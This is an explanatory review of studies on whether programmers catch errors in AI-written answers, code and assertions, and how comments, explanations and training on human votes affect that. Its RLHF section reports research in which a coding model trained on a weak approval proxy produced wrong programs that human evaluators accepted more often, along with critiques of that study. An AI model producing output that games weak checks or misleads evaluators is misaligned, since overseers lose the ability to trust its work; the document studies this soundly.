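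The detection rate of 61% is hard to interpret because the preprint does not report how often participants judged correct answers to be wrong. Most participants knew which answer came from the machine, so they could have been credited with detecting most of the errors by assuming that the machine's answer was wrong, without checking anything. The rate also depends on five answers, whose errors may have been unusually hard or easy to find.

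### How much did the writing matter?

The evidence that the writing was to blame comes mainly from the interviews. Seven of the twelve participants told Kabir and colleagues that logical, insightful explanations and comprehensive, readable solutions had made them believe a wrong answer. Two said they had trusted ChatGPT because it sounded like a person. Six gave language style as a reason for their preferences, but two of them preferred Stack Overflow's casual tone. The other four liked ChatGPT's politeness and structure, and one participant said, "It feels like it's trying to teach me something".

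These comments are useful because participants gave them right after choosing. However, people often don't know why they believed something. Someone who has just learned that they missed an error will look for an explanation, and the quality of the writing is easy to find and less embarrassing than admitting they didn't check.

The ratings also give the explanation little support. Participants scored ChatGPT's answers only 0.09 points higher for comprehensiveness, and lower for conciseness. The survey did not include ratings for politeness or organisation, so the researchers couldn't check whether the errors participants missed were in the most articulate answers. The separate language analysis found that ChatGPT wrote more formally and hedged less, but it did not measure how readers reacted.

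The alternative explanation is that the errors were hard to check in four minutes. A participant who reads a clear explanation and can't find a mistake will accept the answer, and will probably say afterwards that it seemed logical. Participants would therefore say much the same in interviews whether they were persuaded by good writing or unable to check the answer. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to give some readers a polished version of a wrong answer and others a plain version with the same error. They would also need polished and plain versions of correct answers, in case good writing makes people more willing to believe any answer. The Purdue researchers did not edit the answers, though later experiments have varied the explanations that accompany code.

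Another possible cause is lack of knowledge, which six participants blamed. Kabir and colleagues found no significant relation between participants' expertise in a topic and whether they missed errors in answers about it. This is weak evidence that expertise doesn't help, because the sample was small and participants rated their own expertise. They could also skip the topics they knew least about, which would have hidden some of the effect.

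The study shows that people with some programming experience missed many errors even though they were looking for them and had a human answer for comparison. Programmers at work may not be looking for errors, but they can take longer than four minutes and can test the answer on their own program. The miss rate in ordinary use could therefore be higher or lower than 39%.

### Other readers, other questions

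In a larger study, *An empirical study of ChatGPT-3.5 on question answering and code maintenance*, Kabir, Hassan and colleagues (2023) gave 30 Java developers ten pairs of answers each, without telling them which came from ChatGPT. (The lead author, at Virginia Tech, is not the Kabir who led the Purdue study.) The developers chose ChatGPT's answer in 203 of 300 comparisons (68%). The rate was 83% for questions about concepts and 60% for debugging questions.

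The two studies used very different questions and answers. In the Purdue study, ChatGPT had answered five of the eight questions wrongly. Kabir, Hassan and colleagues took their questions from 130 Stack Overflow threads that programmers had linked to in their own projects, and judged that none of the answers from ChatGPT or Stack Overflow was fundamentally wrong. That test was looser than Purdue's sentence-by-sentence audit, but the result suggests that the developers were mostly choosing between two workable answers. Kabir, Hassan and colleagues also gave ChatGPT a shortened version of each question, whereas the Purdue team pasted in the whole post.

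When both answers work, choosing the clearer one makes sense. One question asked how to read and write settings in the Windows registry from Java. ChatGPT gave and explained two short examples that used an existing library. The most popular human answer gave 386 lines of code and told the reader to copy and paste them. All the researchers preferred ChatGPT's answer.

Kabir, Hassan and colleagues then calculated the correlation between the developers' preferences and their other ratings. A correlation of 0 means two things have no linear relationship, and 1 means they rise together perfectly. Preference had a correlation of 0.70 with readability and 0.73 with informativeness, but only 0.26 with whether the developer considered ChatGPT's answer correct.

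These correlations are consistent with an effect of good writing, but they don't show that developers care more about presentation than about correctness, or that good writing made anyone prefer a wrong answer. Developers marked ChatGPT's answer as correct in 231 of the 300 comparisons, and a rating that seldom changes can't predict much. The researchers suggest that the answers may have differed too little in correctness for it to matter. Developers also rated readability and informativeness just before they stated a preference, and someone who already likes an answer may give it high marks for everything.

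The developers were also more certain about ChatGPT's answers. When judging whether an answer was correct, they chose "unsure" 40 times for ChatGPT's answers and 69 times for the human ones. They called 29 of ChatGPT's answers incorrect and 25 of the human ones. The extra certainty may have been justified if readable answers were easier to check, but they may only have seemed easier to check. The study had no independent record of which developers were right.

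Participants in a smaller study preferred human answers more strongly than Purdue's did. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Are We Ready to Embrace Generative AI for Software Q&A?*, asked seven participants to rate answers to 40 questions about Java and Python, again with the source hidden. Two people were supposed to judge each question, but participants skipped 17% of the questionnaires because they didn't know enough about the topic. The human answer got the higher overall score in 54% of responses and ChatGPT's in 11%, and the remaining third or so were ties. Participants reported a factual error in 27% of ChatGPT's answers and 2% of the human ones.

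Xu and colleagues used questions from 2022, which were too recent to be in the model's training data. All had more than five upvotes and an accepted answer. This selection probably helped the human answers, since it favoured clear questions that someone had solved. One participant preferred a human answer because it used more recent knowledge.

The three studies together look like this:

| Study | Readers | Questions | Human answer preferred | ChatGPT preferred |
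|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kabir and colleagues (Purdue) | 12 | 8 | 65% | 35% |
| Xu and colleagues | 7 | 40 | 54% | 11% |
| Kabir, Hassan and colleagues | 30 | 32 | 32% | 68% |

For Xu and colleagues, the table counts the answer with the higher overall score as the preferred one. All three studies used versions of GPT-3.5, so the wide range in results must come from something else, such as the questions, the readers or the human answers. None of these studies repeats the Purdue comparison with a newer model. Later models make far fewer mistakes on Stack Overflow questions, so in a repeat, programmers would probably prefer the chatbot more often, and a smaller share of the chatbot answers they preferred would be wrong. The remaining errors might not be as easy to catch.

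Participants in the study by Xu and colleagues recognised the source for 86% of questions, a rate similar to that at Purdue. One explained that ChatGPT included many redundant details while people were usually brief, but the human answers to Python questions averaged 323 words, almost twice ChatGPT's 172. A few very long human answers evidently raised that average, because ChatGPT's answer was longer in 235 of 442 pairs. *Flawed but Memorable* (2026), however, describes research in which both students and teachers struggled to tell whether a person or an AI had written an explanation of a programming concept.

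Readers can also separate accuracy from presentation. Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2024) surveyed 14 professionals with at least five years' experience for *An exploratory analysis of Community-based Question-Answering Platforms*. About 57% favoured the human answers for accuracy and examples, while 65% favoured those of GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, for readability, conciseness and explanation. You would expect this pattern if good writing made up for mistakes. But the survey covered only two questions, and 57% of 14 people is eight. The median response on readability was neutral. The professionals also rated statements such as "Human answer is more accurate", so they apparently knew which answer was which.

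The results also depend on which humans the AI is compared with. An accepted answer on Stack Overflow has already satisfied the person who asked, and often many voters. In *Can We Trust AI-Generated Educational Content?* (2023), students compared AI-generated programming exercises and explanations with ones written by other students. On a five-point scale, they rated the AI's code 4.03 for correctness and the students' code 4.09, and they found the two sets of material about equally helpful. None of the differences was significant. *Flawed but Memorable* also mentions studies in which students rated AI explanations of code as more accurate and easier to understand than their peers' explanations.

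### Using an answer instead of rating it

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2023) tested how well students worked with answers, rather than how they rated them. In *Which is a better programming assistant?*, they gave 44 computer science students one hour to complete a programming task, randomly assigning 23 to use ChatGPT and 21 to use Stack Overflow. The table shows average scores out of 100.

| Task | ChatGPT | Stack Overflow |
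|---|---|---|
| Writing an algorithm | 38.7 | 5.0 |
| Using a library | 56.2 | 27.4 |
| Debugging | 65.9 | 84.2 |

Each student did only one of six tasks, so some of these groups had three people. On one debugging task, the ChatGPT users scored 0, 90, 90 and 100, and the Stack Overflow users all scored 90. Without the zero, ChatGPT's average for debugging would rise to 77.5 and most of the gap would disappear. The large difference on algorithms is more convincing, since nine of the twelve Stack Overflow users scored 0. But the Stack Overflow users could only search for existing answers, and several complained that they couldn't find any that fitted the task.

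The students who used ChatGPT knew it made mistakes. Liu and colleagues counted 25 complaints about wrong or outdated answers in the students' comments, more than any other kind of complaint. Yet the students rated ChatGPT 4.0 out of 5 for helpfulness, while the other group rated Stack Overflow 2.5. Their rating was reasonable for the algorithm and library tasks, where they got better results than the Stack Overflow group. A wrong answer can still contain a useful idea, and a student who can run the code may be able to fix it.

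On the first algorithm task, students with ChatGPT had a program running after 22 minutes on average, compared with 51 minutes for the others. But across the algorithm tasks, they took longer to get from a running program to one that passed its first test. Liu and colleagues suggest that errors in ChatGPT's answers may be the reason. In seven comments, participants also mentioned having to understand someone else's code before they could improve it.

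People do not always choose to use what helps them most. *The RealHumanEval* (2024) compared several AI models as assistants for programmers. Programmers spent less time on tasks with GPT-3.5 or Meta's CodeLlama-34b than with the smaller CodeLlama-7b. But they accepted only 5% of CodeLlama-34b's code suggestions, compared with 9% of CodeLlama-7b's and 15% of GPT-3.5's. The difference from GPT-3.5 was statistically significant, but the difference from CodeLlama-7b could be due to chance. The researchers think CodeLlama-34b may have put programmers off by replying with a slight delay and making suggestions that seemed to ignore the surrounding code.

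Convenience can also make people use help they consider worse. In *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (2026), cybersecurity students compared an AI tutor with their human teaching assistants. Among students who had used both for a given purpose, 61% rated the tutor worse at clearing up confusion, 58% at explaining concepts and 50% at finding bugs. The advantage students mentioned most often was that the tutor was always available, and some liked not feeling judged. A student with a bug at midnight may well ask the tutor first, even if they expect a better answer from a teaching assistant in the morning.

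## Whether an explanation helps a programmer spot an error

The Purdue participants blamed clear, logical explanations for the errors they missed, but the researchers had not tested this by varying the explanations. For *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge short pieces of AI-written code, half of them wrong, and varied the comment that came with each piece. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct pieces but only 49% of the wrong ones. The comments made no significant difference overall.

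### An assertion that fails on duplicates

The pieces of code were assertions, lines that state what must be true and raise an error if it is not. Each one expressed a postcondition, a condition that a function's result must meet. For a function that sorts numbers, one postcondition is that no number in the result is smaller than the one before it. Some researchers hope that programmers could check an assertion instead of reading all the code an AI has written. That would save work only if programmers can tell a correct assertion from a wrong one.

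One function in the experiment takes two lists and returns the elements they have in common, sorted and without repeats. Here are its two assertions, with the lists renamed `a` and `b`:

```python
# Correct
assert all(x in a and x in b for x in result) and result == sorted(set(result))

# Wrong
assert result == sorted([x for x in a if x in b and result.count(x) == 1])
```

The wrong assertion compares the result with a list of every element in `a` that is also in `b` and occurs exactly once in the result. If `a` is [1, 1, 2] and `b` is [1, 4], the function correctly returns [1], but the assertion raises an error because its list keeps both 1s from `a`. The `count` condition looks as if it removes repeats, but it counts them in the result, which has none.

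The function's documentation contains two examples, and the wrong assertion passes both because neither has a repeat in the first list. Trying them would reassure a programmer. In the experiment, 92% of those who saw the correct assertion recognised it as correct, but only 10% of those who saw the wrong one recognised it as wrong, the largest gap for any function. On average only about 14 people judged each assertion, so percentages for single functions are rough.

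An assertion counted as correct if it never raised an error on a right result, even if it accepted some wrong ones. For example, the correct assertion above would accept an empty list even when `a` and `b` have elements in common. Participants therefore rated completeness separately.

### Five kinds of comment

Kaufman and colleagues used 26 functions from HumanEval, OpenAI's collection of short Python exercises. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the assertions for an earlier study. Each assertion appeared either without a comment or with one of four kinds of comment, shown here with examples for the correct assertion above.

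| Comment | Compared with the assertion | Example | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 94 seconds |
| Exact | Same meaning | Elements are in both lists, sorted and unique | 115 seconds |
| Over-specified | Stricter | Adds that each element occurs only once in each list | 110 seconds |
| Under-specified | Looser | Leaves out uniqueness | 112 seconds |
| Incorrect | Stricter in one way, looser in another | Adds that no common element is missing, but leaves out sorting and uniqueness | 105 seconds |

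The researchers classified each comment by how well it matched the assertion, not the function. An exact comment on a wrong assertion therefore describes the mistake accurately, and a reader who compares the comment with the documentation might notice the error. An under-specified comment may leave out the condition that is wrong.

Each participant received ten assertions, along with the function's code and documentation, and could assume that the function worked. They said whether each assertion was correct and rated their confidence from 0 to 5. Two thirds of the participants were professional developers.

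### Equally confident when wrong

Participants were about one and a half times as likely to be right about a correct assertion as about a wrong one (odds ratio 2.94). They had some ability to tell the two apart, but they also tended to accept assertions, calling about 62% of them correct. Someone who accepted 62% at random would be right about 62% of the correct assertions and 38% of the wrong ones. Participants beat both figures by about 12 percentage points, so they did better than guessing, even though they caught about half the wrong assertions, the same share a coin toss would catch.

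Participants' confidence didn't reflect their accuracy. It averaged between 3.98 and 4.14 whether the assertion was correct or wrong, and whether or not they had judged it correctly. Participants who caught a wrong assertion took longer, averaging 123 seconds compared with 97 for those who accepted it. Kaufman and colleagues conclude that finding an error takes effort, although some of the extra time may have gone into confirming an error already found. They found no sign that programming experience, skill in Python or regular use of AI predicted accuracy.

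Before the experiment, the researchers registered a prediction that comments would help, but even exact comments produced no significant improvement. The experiment had roughly 140 judgements for each kind of comment, so it could easily have missed an improvement of less than ten percentage points.

Under-specified comments seem to have made participants somewhat worse at judging assertions. They judged 54% correctly with these comments, compared with 63% with no comment. The researchers report a significant difference only between under-specified and exact comments (odds ratio 0.58, p = 0.037), which implies an accuracy of about 67% with exact comments. They did not adjust for comparing several kinds of comment, and this difference would not be significant after the usual adjustment.

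The evidence on confidence is stronger. Confidence averaged 4.25 with under-specified comments and 3.99 with none (p = 0.005). The increase is small, but accuracy did not improve with it. The paper's abstract attributes both effects to "low-quality explanations", although the paper reports them only for under-specified comments.

Leaving something out does more harm than adding something false, possibly because everything in an under-specified comment is true of the assertion, so a reader who compares the two finds no conflict. A false addition does conflict with the assertion, which may make the reader look again.

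### How some errors escape a careful reader

The researchers then asked another ten developers to think aloud while judging assertions for five of the functions, all with exact comments. In 31 of the 50 cases, the developers started from the documentation or the comment and then read the code to confirm what they expected.

The programmers used five strategies, often combining several. In a clause comparison, they matched each requirement of the function with a condition in the assertion. In a logic walk-through, they followed the data through the assertion step by step. They also tried positive examples, which the assertion accepted, and negative examples, which it rejected. Sometimes they relied on intuition.

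Comparing clauses works well when the assertion leaves out a requirement. One function accepts only whole numbers, and a developer noticed straight away that the wrong assertion didn't check for them. But comparing clauses is little help in the two-list example. The documentation specifies common elements, sorted and unique, and the wrong assertion has code that seems to match each of these words. The mistake is in how the pieces of code work together, and it shows only when the first list contains a repeated element.

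A negative example would reveal the error, but the developers mostly used negative examples to confirm a suspicion. They tried one in 18 of the 29 cases where they judged an assertion wrong, and in 14 of those 18 they already had doubts from another strategy. A reader without doubts has little reason to search for the one input that breaks the code. When developers relied at least partly on intuition, they were wrong in 7 of 12 cases, compared with 4 of the other 38.

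The developers judged 39 of the 50 cases correctly, or 78%. The survey results for the same assertions would predict about 56%. Explaining their reasoning to a researcher may have made the developers more careful, though ten people are too few to be sure. Survey participants also often had a worse comment or none, which could explain some of the difference.

Kaufman and colleagues suggest that people may also be biased towards accepting AI output. That bias can't explain the results for a function called `match_parens`, where 82% of participants caught the wrong assertion and only 18% recognised the correct one.

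Beginners often read their expectations into code. In *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*, Zi, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 32 students to predict a program's output, once from a description of the task and once from AI-written code. Twenty-nine of them gave an output that matched the description at least once, even though the code produced something else. Only three said afterwards that they had assumed the code would work as described. This is another reason not to rely on people's own accounts of why they missed an error.

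The assertion experiment was limited to short functions and to assertions from models that are now several generations old. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, or mistakes that are harder to see. The comments differed in accuracy and detail, but the researchers did not compare polished comments with plain ones, or a confident tone with a hesitant one, so the experiment can't show whether good writing misled the Purdue participants.

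### Comments and explanations can increase acceptance

Li, Treude and Turel (2025), in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, had 173 programmers work alone on a JavaScript problem for up to ten minutes. The programmers then received GPT-4's solution, with or without comments, and could revise their own. Those who received comments ended up with code more similar to GPT-4's, even with the comments themselves excluded from the comparison (p = 0.027). The researchers found no sign that experienced programmers were less affected.

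All the GPT-4 solutions were correct, so adopting them was sensible. Comments may have helped people understand the code, or just made it look trustworthy. The researchers would need to include wrong solutions to tell these possibilities apart.

An experiment on code review has the same gap. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people nine pull requests, which are proposed code changes that others can review before they are merged. GPT-4o recommended accepting or rejecting each one. Participants saw the recommendation alone, the recommendation with reasons, or the recommendation with reasons and explanations attached to highlighted code.

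| Shown with the recommendation | Trust in the AI (out of 5) | Recommendations followed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.41 | 67% |
| Reasons | 3.77 | 89% |
| Reasons and explanations attached to code | 3.99 | 77% |

Participants reported the most trust in the AI that explained the most, but they followed it less often than the AI that gave only reasons (77% versus 89%). The difference was not significant after correction, and a fault in the program that assigned the tasks may have affected it. Still, every remark that doubted or disagreed with the AI's reasoning came from someone who had seen the fullest explanations, which gave them more to disagree with.

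That would be useful when the AI is wrong, but in this experiment its recommendation always matched the project's decision. By that standard, participants who overrode it were making mistakes. Gao and colleagues say a test of error detection would also need flawed recommendations.

### Explanations that show where to look

Other experiments found a benefit when the explanation connected a claim to something the reader could check. In *XSearch* (2026), 20 students and researchers chose which of five Python snippets did what a request asked. Half saw highlights linking each part of the request to lines of code. The group with highlights chose correctly 80% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others, and finished 38% faster. In one task, two snippets merged dictionaries, but only one overwrote existing entries as requested. People without highlights tended to choose a snippet because it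 shared words with the request.

The researchers also report a rise from 45% to 85% among programmers of intermediate experience. This result means little, because the published averages add up only if each group had one such person. The averages also imply that the group with highlights had five experts and the other had three, although the researchers describe the groups as matched. This imbalance probably doesn't explain the overall gain, since the experts without highlights did worse than the novices.

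Wu, Klopfenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Viverra*, added comments to AI-written C programs only after a model checker had verified each comment. This software searched for any run of the program that would make the comment false, but it checked a version whose loops repeated at most five times. Crowdworkers who answered ten multiple-choice questions about the programs did better with the comments on eight questions and equally well on two. On a question about the order in which a program prints the points of a network, accuracy rose from 40% to 100%.

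This result doesn't contradict the assertion experiment, because the crowdworkers were not looking for errors. The researchers based every question on a verified fact described in the comments, so a reader could find the answer there. The result shows that people can use true comments, but not how they would react to false ones.

The clearest evidence that explanations can expose errors comes from *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026). Participants, who didn't need programming experience, rated the accuracy of a chatbot's claims about data. Wrong claims averaged 1.63 with no explanation, 0.03 with a code snippet and −2.17 with citations that linked the claim to the analysis behind it. Accurate claims tended to get higher ratings with explanations, so the explanations did not simply make people suspicious.

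Readers still have to understand what they are checking. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) gave marketing and sales professionals plain-language explanations of data analyses by an AI. They warned participants that the AI often made mistakes and offered bonuses to those who were best at finding them. In one task, the AI had to find the best price within a range but tried only a single price. Five of ten people noticed this in an ordinary explanation, and eight of nine noticed it when the explanation set out the steps separately. Only four of nine noticed it when the explanation also listed alternatives to each step. The ordinary explanation described a different AI response, so it is only loosely comparable with the other two. Participants noticed explicit mistakes more often than omissions, so an under-specified comment would also be hard to catch.

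In *HiLDe* (2025), programmers spent an average of 76 seconds on a suggestion before accepting it when the assistant showed alternatives with explanations, compared with 36 seconds when it didn't. Spending longer doesn't always improve checking, though. Participants in the assertion experiment also took longer when there was a comment, but they were no more accurate.

### Changing the wording alone

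*Beyond the Traceback* (2026) comes closer to testing style. An AI rewrote Python's error messages in two ways, one short and practical, the other with more guidance. Programmers found the rewritten messages, especially the short ones, easier to read and less demanding than the originals, but they were not reliably better at fixing the code with them. Clearer text can therefore make a task feel easier without improving the result, although these messages described the programmer's errors and did not hide errors made by the AI.

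*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for mathematics. Nineteen students judged AI answers to competition problems. They were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the AI's working. The difference is about four judgements out of 152, so the working had no clear effect either way. The researchers then used AI models as judges. Neither rewriting the working in another style nor adding wording that expressed how sure the AI was helped these judges catch errors. They did better when the researchers added new information, such as disagreements between several attempts at the same problem.

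In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), an experiment outside programming, hedging helped people only when the hedges were in the right places. When the researchers, who knew which of the AI's statements were wrong, hedged only those, acceptance of them fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of correct statements hardly changed. When they instead placed hedges according to the AI's own uncertainty, 13 of the 42 hedges were on correct statements, and acceptance of those statements fell from 87% to 49%. Acceptance of the errors that the AI failed to flag rose slightly, from 56% to 62%.

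## How training on human approval affects code that is hard to check

Companies train chatbots partly on people's choices between answers, so training can reward errors that people overlook. In an early experiment described in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a small coding model on simulated human approval. People then accepted more of its programs, although hardly any more were correct. Critics have found faults in the experiment. Companies now also train coding models on test results, which reveal some of the errors that people miss.

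### From a choice to a reward

The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A developer shows people two answers to the same request and records which one they prefer. The developer then trains a reward model, a separate model that gives every answer a score, so that the scores predict these choices. The usual formula is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

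where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores. Equal scores predict an even split, and a lead of one point predicts that 73% of people will choose the higher-scoring answer. Finally, the chatbot writes a large number of new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely. People read few of these new answers, because paying them to judge every one would cost too much.

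Suppose 100 people compare a correct but plainly written answer with a wrong one that reads better. Everyone who catches the error chooses the correct answer, and 80% of those who miss it choose the wrong one.

| People who catch the error | People who choose the wrong answer | Score of the wrong answer minus score of the correct one |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 32 (80% of 40) | −0.75 |
| 20 | 64 (80% of 80) | +0.58 |

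The wrong answer gets the higher score when fewer than 37.5% of people notice the error. If 60 people catch it, about the detection rate at Purdue, the wrong answer gets the lower score and training discourages answers like it. If only 20 catch it, training makes such answers more common. RLHF can therefore remove obvious errors while encouraging hidden ones.

Good writing matters in this example because it influences people who missed the error. If they chose at random instead, the wrong answer could never win more than half of the comparisons. Training would then fail to penalise the hidden error but would not favour it.

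### Ten evaluators with ten minutes per program

Wen and colleagues took their programming problems from APPS, a collection of algorithm exercises with an average of 34 tests each. They counted a program as correct only if it passed all the tests. They used a small language model, a seven-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Coder, which they had already trained on correct APPS solutions.

The researchers did not have enough human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they built a substitute. Because people checking programs in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each, the researchers rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the human evaluators' judgements, nearly as high as the correlation between evaluators (0.63). The full set of tests had a correlation of only 0.49.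 The substitute imitated hurried human checking reasonably well, but the training did not use human approval directly.

Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, all experienced in Python, then judged programs the model had written before and after training. They had ten minutes for each program, could run it on their own tests, and did not know which version had written it. They earned more for correct judgements, up to $9 each.

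After training, the share of programs that evaluators approved rose by 14.3 percentage points, while the share that were correct barely changed. The evaluators' error rate rose by almost the same amount, from 31.3% to 45.7%, so nearly all of the extra approvals must have gone to wrong programs. On problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, the evaluators accepted 29.6% of the earlier programs and 47.9% of the later ones.

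Wen and colleagues found several reasons for the decline. The later programs had fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators looked for first. They also had more complicated logic and fewer separate functions, so evaluators relied more on running tests. Those tests were often too simple to expose the errors. One wrong program passed all four of an evaluator's tests but only 27% of the tests in APPS.

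The Purdue participants said clear writing had misled them, but in this experiment the programs became less readable and the evaluators saw no explanations with them. The two accounts are compatible, because readable prose and tangled code can both leave a reader without a reason to reject an answer. However, the experiment doesn't show that RLHF makes code look better.

The researchers also trained a version of the model that received a reward only for passing every test. Its programs became more correct, and its wrong programs misled evaluators far less often. This suggests that the weak reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself.

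### Faults in the experiment

The programming result comes from only ten evaluators. Nine of them made more errors after the model's training, but the average increase was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). Both before and after the training, evaluators spent about nine of the ten minutes allowed on each program, so some probably ran out of time. With more time, they might have found more errors in the complicated programs. However, Wen and colleagues point out that people who supply preferences to AI companies may spend only about a minute on an answer.

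Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the experiment's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found a more specific fault. The training software cut off the ends of about a third of the programming problems, so the model sometimes had to solve a problem without seeing all of it. The software also limited each program to 384 tokens, which may itself have pushed the model towards dense code that fit the limit but was hard to read.

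Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the programming experiment without these limits, but they reran the training for one version of its companion experiment, in which a model answered questions about a long story and argued for its answers. The original software had removed so much of the story that at least 86% of the questions could not be answered. Accuracy had not improved during the original training, but it rose from 49% to 72% in the rerun, which used the full story, a newer model and a prompt with instructions to reason before answering.

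According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers defended the missing information as realistic because human evaluators also work with limited information. Many do, but a developer would normally make sure that the model could read the question, so the reading experiment is poor evidence about ordinary RLHF. The programming experiment is less affected because most of its problems were complete, but the size of the effect it found could be misleading. The models were also small and old by current standards, and the programming problems were more like contest questions than everyday software work.

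### Length and formatting in public votes

Much larger collections of preferences come from public websites. *Chatbot Arena*, by Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, describes a site where anyone can enter a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site had collected more than 240,000 votes by the time of the paper. Developers use such votes to rank models, and Wen and colleagues used them to train one of the reward models in their reading experiment.

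LMSYS, the research group that ran the site, estimated how much the appearance of an answer affected the votes. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the chance that answer A beats answer B depends on the strengths of the two models and on differences in style:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_A-\beta_B+\gamma z)}}$$

Here $\beta$ is a model's strength, $z$ is a difference in style, and $\gamma$ is the effect of that difference on the vote. LMSYS divided the difference in length between the two answers by their combined length, so a 20-token difference counts much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. LMSYS then put all the style measures on a common scale.

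The coefficient was 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If one unit on the common scale is a standard deviation, a typical advantage in length would raise an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 56%, while the same advantage in lists would raise it to less than 51%. Length modestly affects a single vote, but it can change the ranking of models that are close together. After the correction for style, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th place and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

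The correction doesn't show whether voters liked length for its own sake. A longer answer may include a useful explanation or cover a case that the shorter one leaves out, and the formula would count that benefit as an effect of style. LMSYS acknowledged this problem and said it hoped to run randomised trials. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later extended the correction to emojis and emotional tone, but Arena, as the site is now called, notes that this analysis is also observational. A rival site described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) adjusts its rankings for loading time as well as length and formatting.

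*Style Over Substance* (2025) offers more direct evidence that presentation can outweigh accuracy. Answers with factual errors received better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Asking for separate ratings of qualities such as accuracy, instead of one overall verdict, helped AI judges assess accuracy. It did not significantly improve the ratings of crowdworkers, who can't mark an answer down for an error they haven't noticed.

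A model trained on biased votes can also pick up the bias. *From Lists to Emojis* found that models which predict preferences favoured lists, links, bold text and emojis, and that adding biased examples that made up less than 1% of the data was enough to create a significant bias.

### Do votes for code follow the test results?

None of these general votes shows whether people chose broken code. Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, tested this by giving 18 developers pairs of programs, one known to be better. In 660 pairs, one program was correct and the other had failed a test. In 352 pairs, one was faster, and in 207, one was more secure according to a tool that checks code for known flaws. Three developers judged each pair.

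The developers did best on correctness, but the majority still failed to identify the better program in 15% of the pairs. Across the three categories, the failure rate was as high as 40%, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Yet the developers never reported low confidence. They spent an average of 7.8 minutes on each pair, so haste does not fully explain the errors.

These results matter for RLHF because reward models learn from this kind of choice between two programs. The developers said they could test whether a program worked, but that judging its speed and security required specialist knowledge. A reward model trained on their choices would therefore learn a fair amount about correctness and much less about speed and security. The researchers removed the comments from most of the programs before the comparison, partly because AI-written comments can make faulty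 code "sound right", so votes on code with its comments could be less accurate.

*SWE-IF* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared votes with test results on a larger scale, though less directly. It used AI model ratings based on more than 800,000 LMArena votes about code, and tested 31 models on two collections of programming tasks. It also measured how often each model followed instructions about the form of the code, such as keeping lines under 80 characters or limiting the number of branches in a function.

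A mixture of test results and instruction-following predicted the ratings better than either measure alone. For everyday programming tasks, the best mixture gave instruction-following a weight of 40% or 70%, depending on the type of correlation. Instruction-following alone predicted the ranking better than test results alone did on everyday tasks, but test results were the better predictor on contest problems.

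This doesn't show that voters accepted broken code in return for tidy formatting, because the researchers compared overall ratings of models, not individual votes. The same models may be good at tests and at pleasing users for other reasons. The researchers also chose the weights that gave the highest correlation, so the mixture could not correlate less well with the ratings than either measure alone. Following instructions is also a real virtue, and the ratings already corrected for style. But form and correctness can conflict. When Zhong and colleagues added five instructions about form to the everyday tasks, the models' success on the tests fell by an average of about 6%, or 9% if the instructions arrived one at a time.

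Letting people run the code gives them better evidence. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a voting site that runs programs from two models and displays the results side by side. In one example, two programs for a photo gallery both looked reasonable as code, but only one produced a good gallery. The site shows both results at the same time so that voters don't simply reward the faster model.

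Zhuo and colleagues collected 4,731 votes from conversations in which users had run the code. Most of the AI judges they tried agreed more closely with these votes when they could see the results of running the code. The researchers did not ask the same people to vote before and after running the code, so the study can't show how many votes would have changed. Running code also reveals only what the user tries, so a voter can see that a button is missing but not that a form would let an attacker into the database.

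### Rewards from running tests

Coding models now learn from tests as well as from human preferences. The model writes a program, the training software runs it on a set of tests, and the model is rewarded if the program passes. Zhong and colleagues describe passing tests as a dominant reward in this kind of training but an incomplete measure of good code.

Tests catch many errors that a reader could miss. A program that crashes or returns the wrong result on a tested input gets no reward, however sensible it looks. But faulty code can pass a weak test and get a reward, as it would have with the programmer's own test in the earlier example of repeated customer numbers. Tests also don't score the explanation, and most of GPT-3.5's wrong answers in the Purdue audit had no fault in their code. The developer needs another check, such as an AI reviewer, to measure security and readability.

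A single test often reveals little about whether a program is correct. *ACES* (2026) considered every combination of a correct program, a wrong program and a test, using three collections of short Python exercises. The table gives the results for two of the collections.

| Result of the test | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Only the correct program passed | 22.6% | 30.7% |
| Both passed or both failed | 72.2% | 59.1% |
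| Only the wrong program passed | 5.3% | 10.2% |

These figures leave out tests that gave the same result for every program, so the full share of uninformative tests was higher. A set of tests can be much more reliable than one test, since a wrong program has to pass all of them to go undetected. But the choice of tests matters a lot. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the model's programs hardly improved when the reward was based on two easy tests, but they did improve when it was based on the full set.

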